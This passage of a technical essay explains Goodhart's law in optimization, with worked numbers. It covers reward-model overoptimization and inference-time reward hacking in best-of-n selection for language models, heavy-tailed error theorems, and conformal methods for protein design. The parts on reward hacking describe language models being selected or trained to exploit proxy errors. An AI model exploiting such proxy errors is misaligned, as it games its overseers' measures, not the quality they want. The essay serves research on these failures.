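| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 91% |

The model could have written any winner on its first try, so the support hasn't changed, but the team still runs out of evidence as n grows. At n = 1,000, there is about an even chance that none of the team's rated answers scores as high as the winner, in which case the team must extrapolate, as the hiring firm did for a score of 135. The divergence is a poor measure of this problem, because it rises only from 3.6 to 8.2 between n = 100 and n = 10,000, while the value of the team's ratings falls a hundredfold.

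### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3-era models, which are now several generations old, but later work still starts from their results.

Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its scores, which they called the gold reward, correspond to V. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels to serve as proxies. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and measured the gold scores of the selected answers.

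The gold score first rose with n and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

fitted best-of-n well. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting height at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, for example, the curve would not bring it back to the level of an unselected answer until n reached about five million.

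Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less under strong selection. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Selection improved a larger language model's answers less, but their gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the proxy scored highly. The curve they fitted for this method was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

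They interpreted these curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants. For regressional Goodhart, they assumed that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, and derived the shrinkage formula that the executive used for her projects. Under that formula, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so the formula can't explain why the gold score falls. It can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, and they connected this gap with α. They attributed the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection moves the answers out of the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Causal Goodhart would look like the regressional kind in their data. If informative answers are both better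 and longer, a proxy that rewards length will also select long answers that aren't informative. They didn't expect adversarial effects from models of that strength.

The extremal reading needs some care for best-of-n, because strong selection takes the winners into a thinly sampled part of the proxies' training distribution, not outside it. The proxies were trained on pairs of answers from the same language model that writes the winners. If the average gold score rose with the proxy score all the way to the top, a larger n could only help. The observed fall in gold score therefore implies that, for at least some prompts, the highest-scoring answers were already worse than those slightly below them before any selection. Reinforcement learning is different because it changes the language model, which may start to write answers that the original would practically never have produced.

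Gao and colleagues also used their fitted curve to estimate how much collecting fresh labels would help during reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score should rise by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Fresh labels would then reduce the losses they called extremal but not the regressional ones. This is plausible because a new proxy trained in the same way will have its own noise.

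The gold scores in the experiments are the output of a model. People's labels can also differ from what people want, and the experiments leave that error out.

### How much reward-model error best-of-n can tolerate

A team usually validates a reward model by its average error on ordinary answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what that check guarantees about the selected answer. They write the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base distribution as ε.

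By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error among winners is at most ε times the square root of the mean squared density ratio. This bound is 7.1ε for n = 100 and grows like ε√(n/2) for large n. The average error is usually below this bound. Errors in the hiring firm's test had a standard deviation of 10, so the bound for the best of 100 applicants was 71 points, but the actual average was about 18.

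In a worse hypothetical case, a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers exactly right but gives the highest possible score to the remaining one, which is worthless. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is then worthless about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for 100 answers and 63% for 1,000. A team that checked 1,000 randomly sampled answers would have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

Selecting from too few answers is also costly, because there may be no good answer among them. Huang and colleagues describe this cost by comparing best-of-n with some better distribution of answers that one would like to match. The comparison depends on coverage, meaning how readily the language model already produces the answers in that better distribution. They measure it by C, the average density ratio among those answers, so a lower C means better coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms,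 and with values on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss from using best-of-n is at most

C/n + √(n ε²).

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. With the best choice of n, the loss scales as ε^(2/3) in the worst case, while Huang and colleagues' best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and C is close to 1, the two losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

Best-of-n does better when the density ratio of the desired answers has a modest maximum as well as a modest average, as it does for problems with a right answer. If 10% of a model's answers are correct, drawing only from the correct ones makes each ten times as common, so the average and maximum density ratios are both 10. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to the best possible.

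Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious method. It picks answers at random, with probabilities proportional to how far their scores exceed a threshold, and a separate setting limits how large the density ratio can become. They tested it on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the unaided language model Phi-3-Mini, using up to 8,192 answers per problem:

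| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution made a large difference with the weakest reward model and a negligible one with the two strongest. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its setting but kept n fixed at a very high value.

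Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n than Block's earlier paper. They argue that average true reward is an artificial target when people have only compared pairs of answers. They instead measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than an ordinary one, and measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two ordinary answers. Since the density ratio is at most n, selection can multiply that error by no more than about n. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, because a rare answer of enormous value can dominate an average but counts as only one win in a win rate.

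### Limiting the selection

In both papers, a large enough n can do harm. Sriraman and Block propose drawing many answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M of scores. With M = 20 and 1,000 answers, the system picks at random from the 50 highest-scoring answers. The density ratio stays at about 20 even if the system draws a million answers.

This method works by fixing how strongly the system selects. By the reward model's scores, a random answer from the top 5% beats an ordinary answer 97.5% of the time, the same rate as the best of 39 answers. The mean squared density ratios are also nearly equal, at 20 and 19.8. Extra answers do no harm because, past a certain point, the system gains almost nothing from them. Sriraman and Block themselves expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where nobody needs that guarantee.

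Other methods give high-scoring answers a better chance of being picked but don't always take the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. It helped only modestly, since no single setting for how strongly to favor high scores was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautious the choice is for each prompt, based on how the scores are spread near the top.

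A team could also keep ordinary best-of-n and look for the best n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a method for finding it from answers with both proxy and true scores. The winner's average quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although they state that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy scores are between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The winner is then worth 0.49 on average for n = 1, 0.90 for n = 10, 0.10 for n = 1,000 and nearly 1 for n = 100,000. There is a single peak if average V rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases, but the team would need rated answers with proxy scores near the top to know that.

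Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, try to find the turning point without any ratings. They gave reward-model scores to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so wrong answers could overtake at the very top. If both sets of scores are normal, this happens at roughly

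n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, a difference in means of 1 puts the turning point at about 23 answers, and a difference of 1.5 puts it at about 1,100. Small errors in the estimates can therefore shift the turning point a lot. Yano and colleagues' rule fits two normal curves to the scores as they arrive, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops sampling at the estimated turning point. With a reward model especially prone to losing accuracy as more answers are sampled, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the problems where accuracy would have declined, and used fewer answers. It didn't improve accuracy on the other problems.

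All of these methods leave the reward model unchanged. Better labels can improve it, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that the benefit depends on how well the labelled answers cover the ones that optimization will favour. For best-of-n, a team can get such answers by running the selection and having people rate the winners. Rating twenty winners from groups of 100 requires generating 2,000 answers, and by the effective-sample measure it provides as much information about such winners as rating 1,000 ordinary answers. If the team later raises n to 1,000, those twenty ratings will be equivalent to about four ratings of the new winners.

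## When the highest scores are mostly errors

As Gao and colleagues selected harder, the gold score of their chosen answers eventually fell, which normally distributed noise can't explain. A simple fault in the scoring is enough to cause such a fall, even without a new kind of answer or any change in how scores relate to value.

### One faulty score in a thousand

Suppose the true value V of an item has a standard normal distribution, and its score U equals V, except that one item in 1,000, chosen at random, gets a score of 10 regardless of its true value. The items with faulty scores have an average true value of 0. Over all items, the average error is 0.01, and the correlation between U and V is about 0.95.

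Someone scores n items and picks the highest. With probability 0.999ⁿ none of them is faulty, and the pick is the best of the n. Otherwise the pick is almost certainly a faulty item, worth 0 on average. The table compares this proxy with one that has ordinary normal noise and the same correlation:

| Items scored | Average V of the pick, faulty scores | Average V of the pick, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
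| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 3.5 |

The proxies perform about equally well with up to 100 items. The faulty proxy does best with about 130 items, and by 5,000 it has lost almost all the gain from selection.

The items and the scoring are the same in every row. Items that score 3 are worth 3 and items that score 10 are worth 0 on average, before and after selection. Selection only makes a score of 10 more common. Only 0.1% of all items have that score, but 63% of the winners do when n is 1,000. This is a covariate shift by the definitions used for the hiring firm, with no conditional shift or support problem.

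A chooser who knew about the fault could ignore every 10 and take the highest remaining score. With 1,000 items, that pick would be worth 3.2 on average. This rule still uses a forecast of V from U, like the executive's, but the forecast isn't shrinkage in the usual sense, because it leaves nearly every score unchanged and moves the highest score, 10, to the middle of the ranking.

The correlation is the same for both proxies, so it can't be used to detect any of this. In practice, the measured correlation may be even higher than 0.95. A random sample of 100 items has a 90% chance of containing no faults, in which case the measured correlation is perfect.

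### Light and heavy tails

Most errors vary in size more than this one. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) let the error X be any random quantity independent of V and study how the average V of items scoring at least t changes as t rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also contains the proofs.

An item worth v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the share of items worth v by a factor proportional to P(X ≥ t − v), so its effect depends on how quickly that probability changes with v. If the errors are standard normal and the threshold is 6, items worth 2 pass about 32,000 times as often as items worth 0. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, items worth 2 pass only 3.4 times as often at a threshold of 6, and only 6% more often at a threshold of 100. With such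 errors, passing a very high threshold is almost no evidence about V.

The second kind of error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Thomas and Kwa's main theorem assumes a slightly stronger version of this property. It also assumes that V has a finite average and that, for large x, the chance of V exceeding x is smaller than the chance of the error exceeding x by more than a factor of x. Under these assumptions, the average V of the passing items approaches the average V of all items as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. With the 1/x³ errors and a standard normal V, the average V of the passing items is about 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at a threshold of 100.

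The proof divides the passing items into four groups by their value:

- Items with very low V are too rare to affect the average.
- Items with ordinary V all pass about equally often, because the error's tail is so flat, so their average hardly changes.
- Items with a fairly high V and a fairly large error are rare, because a heavy-tailed sum usually becomes large through one huge part.
- Items with V near t or above are much rarer than errors of that size. They have to be more than t times rarer, since each of them adds at least about t to the total.

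A second theorem covers light-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, tends to zero as t grows, and V has a finite average but no upper limit. Then the average V of the passing items grows without limit as the threshold rises. For any c, items worth more than c + 1 eventually pass so much more often than items worth less than c that almost none of the passing items are worth less than c. Normal errors satisfy the tail condition. Exponential errors, with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, are a borderline case. Items worth 2 pass 7.4 times as often as items worth 0 at every high threshold, and for a standard normal V the average settles at 1.

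"Catastrophic" here means only that the gain from selection is lost. Thomas and Kwa also show that with independent errors, the selected items can't be worse on average than random ones. For any given error x, an item passes if V is at least t − x, and setting a minimum for V can't lower its average.

Heavy-tailed errors are common, at least in science. Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times more frequent than they would be under a normal distribution. But the theorem requires the errors to have a heavier tail than the goal, V, and Bailey's comparison only describes the errors. If V has the heavier tail, very high scores consist almost entirely of real value.

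### A small divergence can do as much damage

The previous section used KL divergence to measure how far selection moves a distribution. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalize this divergence, hoping to keep the model where its reward is still accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when the errors are heavy-tailed.

With the 1/x³ errors, an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion items. If training makes such errors occur once in a thousand items and leaves the relative frequencies of all other items unchanged, the average score rises by about 15, but the average V barely moves. The divergence is only 0.02 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. These errors have become a billion times more common, but they are still so rare that they add little to the divergence, which is an average logarithm.

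### Weak and strong Goodhart laws

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same sum of goal and error, but look at the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. They use the term "weak Goodhart law" for cases where this correlation tends to zero as selection gets stricter, and "strong Goodhart law" for cases where it becomes negative.

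In a simple case, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1, the overall correlation between score and V is 0.94. About a tenth of the items score above 1, and their average V is 0.9. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't change that average, and the correlation between score and V among the items above the threshold is exactly zero.

If the error follows a power law instead, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. Suppose the error's density falls as x⁻³·⁵ and the threshold is 10. A worthless item needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and an item worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. With this power law, errors above any level exceed it by two thirds of that level on average, so the worthless items that pass have an average score of 16.7, while the passing items worth 1 average 16. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculation, as the threshold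 rises, the average V first increases, then drops sharply and ends up at 0.5, the same as with no selection.

Correlation among the top scorers is an odd way to judge selection, however, because it tends to zero even with normal errors, when V keeps improving. In the hiring example it fell to 0.38 in the top tenth, but those were still the right people to hire. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore call the case with normal errors benign and redefine the weak and strong cases by the average V. Goodhart's law is weak if the average V stays some distance below its maximum, and strong if it tends to its minimum. Under these definitions, the power-law example is only weak.

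El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that with a correlation of ρ it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. This seems far too strict as a general rule. For the faulty scores, it would mean stopping at the top third, although selection kept helping up to the best of about 130. With normal errors, there is no need to stop at all. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the rule gives a limit of one in 256, but the harm begins at around one in four million. A correlation alone doesn't determine a safe limit, which supports their broader conclusion that "a mere correlation" is a weak argument for the safety of maximizing a measure.

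Their simulation of a recommender system illustrates the danger. The recommender's measure of user satisfaction underestimates how quickly users become attached to what they are shown. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

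### Errors that depend on the value

Except for the result on KL divergence, the theorems so far assume that V and the error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption in two cases.

In the first, V and the error are jointly normal. The average V of items scoring above a high threshold m is then about m times Cov(U, V)/Var(U). So a validated positive correlation between U and V, however small, is enough to show that stricter selection helps. The selected items can even be worth more than their scores. For example, if V has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25 and their covariance is −0.4, each point of score corresponds to an average of 1.33 points of value.

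In the second case, V is exponentially distributed, and items with lower V tend to get larger, heavy-tailed errors. As the threshold rises, selection picks out the worst items, and their average V tends to zero, its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that this average falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. That seems to contradict the earlier results, but fewer items pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter. In the limit, their formula makes the average V equal to the fraction of items selected, whatever the tail.

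Error that depends on V can do harm even if it averages zero at every value of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error also has the same variance at every value of V, but a heavier tail at lower values. The average V of the selected items then falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

The highest scores can be mostly errors even when the errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, items with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. Almost every very high score then belongs to a mediocre item with a large positive error, so the average V approaches 1 as the score rises. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because with normal errors the mediocre items that reach very high scores are mostly those with V near 1.) If every item had such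 errors, the average V at a score of u would be u/5, and stricter selection would keep raising it without limit. Strict selection therefore does worse in the example, even though the best items are measured more accurately.

Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between errors and true quality explains why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Selection shouldn't eventually backfire if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and Kwa's team found evidence of light tails. When they scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model with an open reward model, the scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. An automated search for high-scoring text reached a score of only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But they could not search all possible text, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open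 ones did not.

### Extremal Goodhart with a single distribution

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall to extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant's toy model of this variant has only one distribution, although he and Manheim describe the variant as a movement into new territory, which sounds like a distribution shift. In the model, U and V are correlated normal variables, except that no points exist outside a large circle around the origin. If someone samples k points and takes the one with the highest U, V at first improves along with U as k grows. Eventually the pick lies close to the point on the circle with the highest U, where V is zero.

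Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both standard deviations are 1 and the circle has a radius of 4. The circle cuts off only about 0.3% of the points and hardly affects the correlation. The average V at each score is:

| Score U | Average V |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 4.0 | 0 |

This relation holds for all the points before anyone selects, and taking the highest of k points doesn't change it. A basketball scout who chose players by height would have the same problem. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, who belonged to the same population and was the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

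In these models, regressional and extremal Goodhart both depend on the average V at each score in the base distribution. The problem is regressional if that average keeps rising, but more slowly than the score, and extremal if it falls at the highest scores. The two therefore don't differ in whether they involve conditioning or distribution shift. Anyone who counts extremal Goodhart as a shift because selection makes high scores more common must count regressional Goodhart as one too.

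Heavy-tailed noise makes even this distinction less clear. Independent error is the textbook case of regressional Goodhart, but when its tails are heavy, the average V also starts to fall as selection gets stronger. A falling gold score is therefore not enough to show extremal Goodhart.

"New territory" is still a fair description of the chooser's knowledge, since the high scores may lie beyond anything the chooser has checked.

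### When a Bayesian prefers a lower score

A Bayesian who knows the joint distribution of U and V can handle all of these cases by picking the item with the highest expected V given its score. That item often will not have the highest score.

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, gives an example in which someone reads the results of 2,000 trials of health interventions. The interventions' true quality is standard normal. Half the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, but the reader can't tell which are which. A result should be multiplied by 0.5 if it comes from a precise trial and by 0.1 if it comes from a noisy one. High results are more likely to come from noisy trials, so the forecast weights the two multipliers by their probabilities:

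| Trial result | Chance that the trial was precise | Forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2.6 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 10.0 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

An intervention with a result of 2.6 is a better choice than one with a result of 4.5. In a more realistic version, the noise varies continuously across trials and has no upper limit. The forecast quality then peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and does not rise again at higher results. No single trial could therefore convince the reader that an intervention is in the top quarter.

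If the reader knew how noisy each trial was, the forecast would rise steadily with the result within each group, as it did for the executive's projects. The forecast falls only because the data don't include each trial's noise level.

The reader's conclusions also depend on assuming that quality is normally distributed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Neyman's post objected that if quality has a fat tail and the best intervention is ten standard deviations above average, normal errors will hardly matter. In A/B testing, Mudd and colleagues' hybrid method trusts very large estimates almost completely, because it assumes that a few changes have large effects. Cunningham (2024), by contrast, argues in *Too Much Good News is Bad News* that a measured gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but a gain of 50% with the same precision probably means that somebody set up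 the experiment incorrectly. Both can be right if true effects have heavier tails than sampling noise and setup mistakes have heavier tails than true effects. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review formal proofs that a Bayesian with such beliefs will disregard an extreme enough observation, but they caution that the proofs don't extend to models as complex as those in routine use.

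### Looking for the turning point

A chooser can sometimes see the danger in the scores alone, without knowing any true values. Cunningham uses Tweedie's formula for this. When it came up for A/B tests, the errors were normal and the effects could have any distribution. Now let V be standard normal and the independent error have any distribution, and write f(u) for the density of scores. Exchanging the roles of V and the error in the formula gives

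E[V | U = u] = −f′(u)/f(u).

The average V at a score u equals the proportional rate at which the density of scores is falling there. If that rate increases with the score, as in a normal tail, average V rises. If the rate is constant, average V stays the same, and if the rate decreases, as in a power-law tail, average V falls. For example, a tail proportional to u⁻⁴ gives an average V of 4/u.

This test relies on V being normal and independent of the error. The faulty scores violate independence, but a histogram would still show the problem. Among 5,000 scores, about five would be exactly 10, and the next highest would be around 3.7. Checking those five items would reveal the fault, whereas checking 100 random items would probably miss it.

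Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, so a firm limit on optimization is necessary. They are right if the developers know only a correlation, which is compatible with a turning point at 130 items, at four million or nowhere. But someone who draws from a fixed pool can look for the turning point by checking high scorers, at least up to the highest score drawn so far. Maier and colleagues also think the strong Goodhart law is plausibly the default under heavy optimization. The theorems don't establish that, because in them the outcome depends on the tails of the goal and the error and on how the two are related, and the paper doesn't measure either.

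## Designing new proteins instead of picking from a tested pool

In the examples so far, the candidates already existed, but a protein engineer often has to create them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence lists them in order. The engineer might measure how brightly a few hundred proteins glow and fit a model that predicts brightness from sequence. An algorithm then searches for new sequences with higher predictions than any she has measured. V is a protein's true brightness, and U is the model's prediction. Nobody has made the protein the algorithm selects, and it may not resemble any she measured.

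Researchers call this offline model-based optimization when the engineer has only a fixed dataset and can't take new measurements during the search. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) argues that this kind of design necessarily involves a distribution shift, because proteins with unprecedented properties must come from a different distribution than the measured ones.

### A line fitted between 0 and 1

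Suppose the inputs are numbers instead of sequences, and the true value at x is x − x²/3. The engineer measures many points spread evenly between 0 and 1, without error, and fits a straight line by least squares, which gives 0.056 + 0.667x. Between 0 and 1, the line is never off by more than 0.056, and its correlation with the true values is 0.99. She then uses the line to look for the best x between 0 and 3. Because the line keeps rising, she picks 3, where the line predicts 2.06 but the true value is 0.

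The inputs have moved from between 0 and 1 to 3, while the true value at each x has stayed the same. With x as the feature, this is a covariate shift. Leaving the measured range isn't harmful in itself. The best x, 1.5, is also outside it, and if the true relation had been a straight line, the prediction at 3 would have been correct.

The chosen point, 3, is also outside the support of the measured data. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as common, but the density ratio at 3 is unbounded because the measurements could not have included that point. Reweighting the measured points can't fix this, since they fit a curve that keeps rising after 1 just as well as one that falls.

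Measurement errors cause a separate problem, because the same errors affect both the model's predictions and the choice of x. Suppose every x is worth 0. The engineer measures only x = 0 and x = 1, each with an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and draws a line through the two results. At any x fixed in advance, such as 3, the line's prediction is right on average. But she picks the x from 0 to 3 with the highest prediction, which is 3 if the line slopes upwards and 0 otherwise. The prediction at the x she picks averages 1.69, and this overestimate is the optimizer's curse. If she had taken the better of the two measured points, its measurement would have averaged 0.56, as with Smith and Winkler's two equal alternatives. The overestimate is three times as large with the line because she searches three times as far.

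A second pair of measurements, used only for the forecast, would remove this error, but it would not correct for a curve that bends after 1.

Shrinkage doesn't help with the bend either. The executive could shrink her estimates because she knew the average and spread of the population her projects came from. In the first example, the engineer could try to estimate how much to shrink by regressing her measured values on the line's predictions. For a least-squares line this regression always has a slope of 1, so she would not shrink her forecast of 2.06. Not shrinking is right for points between 0 and 1, but she has no measurements at points like 3.

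A Bayesian can instead put a prior on the whole curve. Protein engineers often use Gaussian process regression, in which the uncertainty of a prediction grows with distance from the data. But how fast it grows depends on the prior, and Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that Bayesian intervals generally aren't guaranteed to contain the true value at a given rate.

### Intervals that allow for the feedback

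In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call the engineer's situation "feedback covariate shift". The training sequences are independent draws from one distribution, and the design comes from a second distribution that, unlike in standard covariate shift, depends on the training data. The distribution of V for a given sequence stays the same, because nature determines how bright a protein is.

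They built on conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on known cases into intervals with guaranteed coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. In a simple version, the engineer holds back some measured sequences, measures the model's error on each, and finds the distance that 90% of these errors stay within. With a small allowance for sample size, predictions plus or minus that distance contain the true value at least 90% of the time. This works for any model if new sequences come from the same distribution as the held-back ones.

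Designs don't come from the training distribution, so the method weights each held-back error by the sequence's density ratio, which is its probability under the design distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. The design also gets a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. If the design has more than 10% of the total weight, its 90% interval is infinitely wide. With 10,000 held-back sequences, whose density ratios average about 1, this happens when the design's ratio exceeds about 1,100.

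Holding sequences back removes the feedback, because their errors played no part in the search. An engineer with only a hundred measurements may not want to spare any, so Fannjiang and colleagues also give a version that uses all of them:

1. Take one brightness that the design might turn out to have, and add the design to the data as if it had that brightness.
2. Leave out one measured sequence, refit the model, and calculate the model's error on that sequence. Weight the error by the density ratio that the design algorithm would have given the sequence if it had used this refitted model.
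3. Repeat step 2 for every measured sequence.
4. Keep the proposed brightness in the interval unless the design's own error is unusually large compared with the weighted errors.
5. Repeat for every other possible brightness.

They first tested this on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 sites. Other researchers had already measured all 8,192 combinations, so the true brightness of every design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a model to 96, 192 or 384 random combinations, then drew a design with probability proportional to exp(λ × prediction). A larger λ favors high predictions more strongly. For blue fluorescence, coverage never rose above 92.4% against a target of 90%, so the intervals were hardly wider than they needed to be. But with λ = 6 and 96 or 192 training sequences, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data. Weights that ignored the feedback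 often gave even wider intervals.

The intervals can show when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of one of the original proteins. For blue fluorescence, that probability was still rising at λ = 6.

The second test used the protein shell of a virus that carries genes into cells in gene therapy. The data included about 8.5 million variants, and V was how well a variant packages its genetic cargo. Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ. At the largest λ, however, more than 17% of the designs had infinitely wide intervals, which always contain the true value, so the finite intervals must have contained it only about 88% of the time.

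The guarantee requires overlap, which means the training distribution must be able to produce every sequence the algorithm might propose. Both experiments met this condition by construction, because Fannjiang and colleagues could only check coverage on sequences that someone had measured. The experiments therefore test the method on shifted inputs and feedback, but not on designs outside the training distribution's support. The guarantee does not cover points outside that support, such as x = 3.

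The 90% is also an average over all the datasets and designs that might have arisen. If an engineer compares many intervals and makes the protein with the highest lower bound, she is selecting again, and the 90% needn't hold for that protein. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore consider the method most useful for choosing a design algorithm or its settings, and less suitable for choosing individual proteins.

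### Deciding how far to extrapolate

*Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) presents a method for that choice. The engineer lists some design algorithms or settings and defines success, for example as at least 10% of designs beating a threshold. For each setting, the method calculates the success rate the model predicts, then corrects it using the model's errors on held-out sequences, weighted by density ratio. Moving further from the measured sequences shrinks the effective sample size, as raising n did for best-of-n, so a setting that goes too far fails for lack of evidence. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

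Choosing among settings by noisy forecasts could reintroduce the optimizer's curse. Fannjiang and Park guard against picking a setting that passes by luck by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of settings. With 20 settings and a permitted error rate of 10%, each setting is tested at an error rate of 0.5%. The guarantee requires known density ratios, but in simulated protein and RNA tasks the method still often picked successful settings with estimated ratios.

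In *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Choi (2026) tries to certify individual designs by giving each a lower bound on its value. Choi tested this in a simulation much like the fitted line, with training inputs between −1.5 and 1.5 and candidates between 1.55 and 3. The model predicted that every candidate would beat the target, but only 41% did. Ordinary conformal bounds were meant to hold for 90% of candidates but held for 41.6%. Weighted bounds held for 99.0% and certified 16.7% of the candidates, almost all correctly. Choi used the true strength of the search to calculate the weights, because estimating it made most of the bounds useless.

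The simulation also shows why a correction based on the score alone isn't enough. By Choi's formulas, the candidates at 1.68 and 2.58 have the same prediction, 1.76, but their true values are 1.63 and 0.42. The average V at a given U therefore depends on which candidates the search reaches. If U is the only feature, design can cause a conditional shift, even though V at each x never changes. Choi's bounds can distinguish the two candidates because the simulated model also outputs an uncertainty, 0.12 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

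Choi's theorem requires a bounded density ratio, so the data used to calibrate the bounds must overlap with the candidates. The paper doesn't report where those data lie. Between −1.5 and 1.5, the model never overestimates by more than one unit of its reported uncertainty, but at 2.58 it overestimates by three units. Accurate measurements from the training range alone could not have revealed an error that large.

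A simpler safeguard is to restrict the search. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) rules out any wing whose distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data exceeds a fixed limit. Other methods lower the model's predictions for unfamiliar designs.

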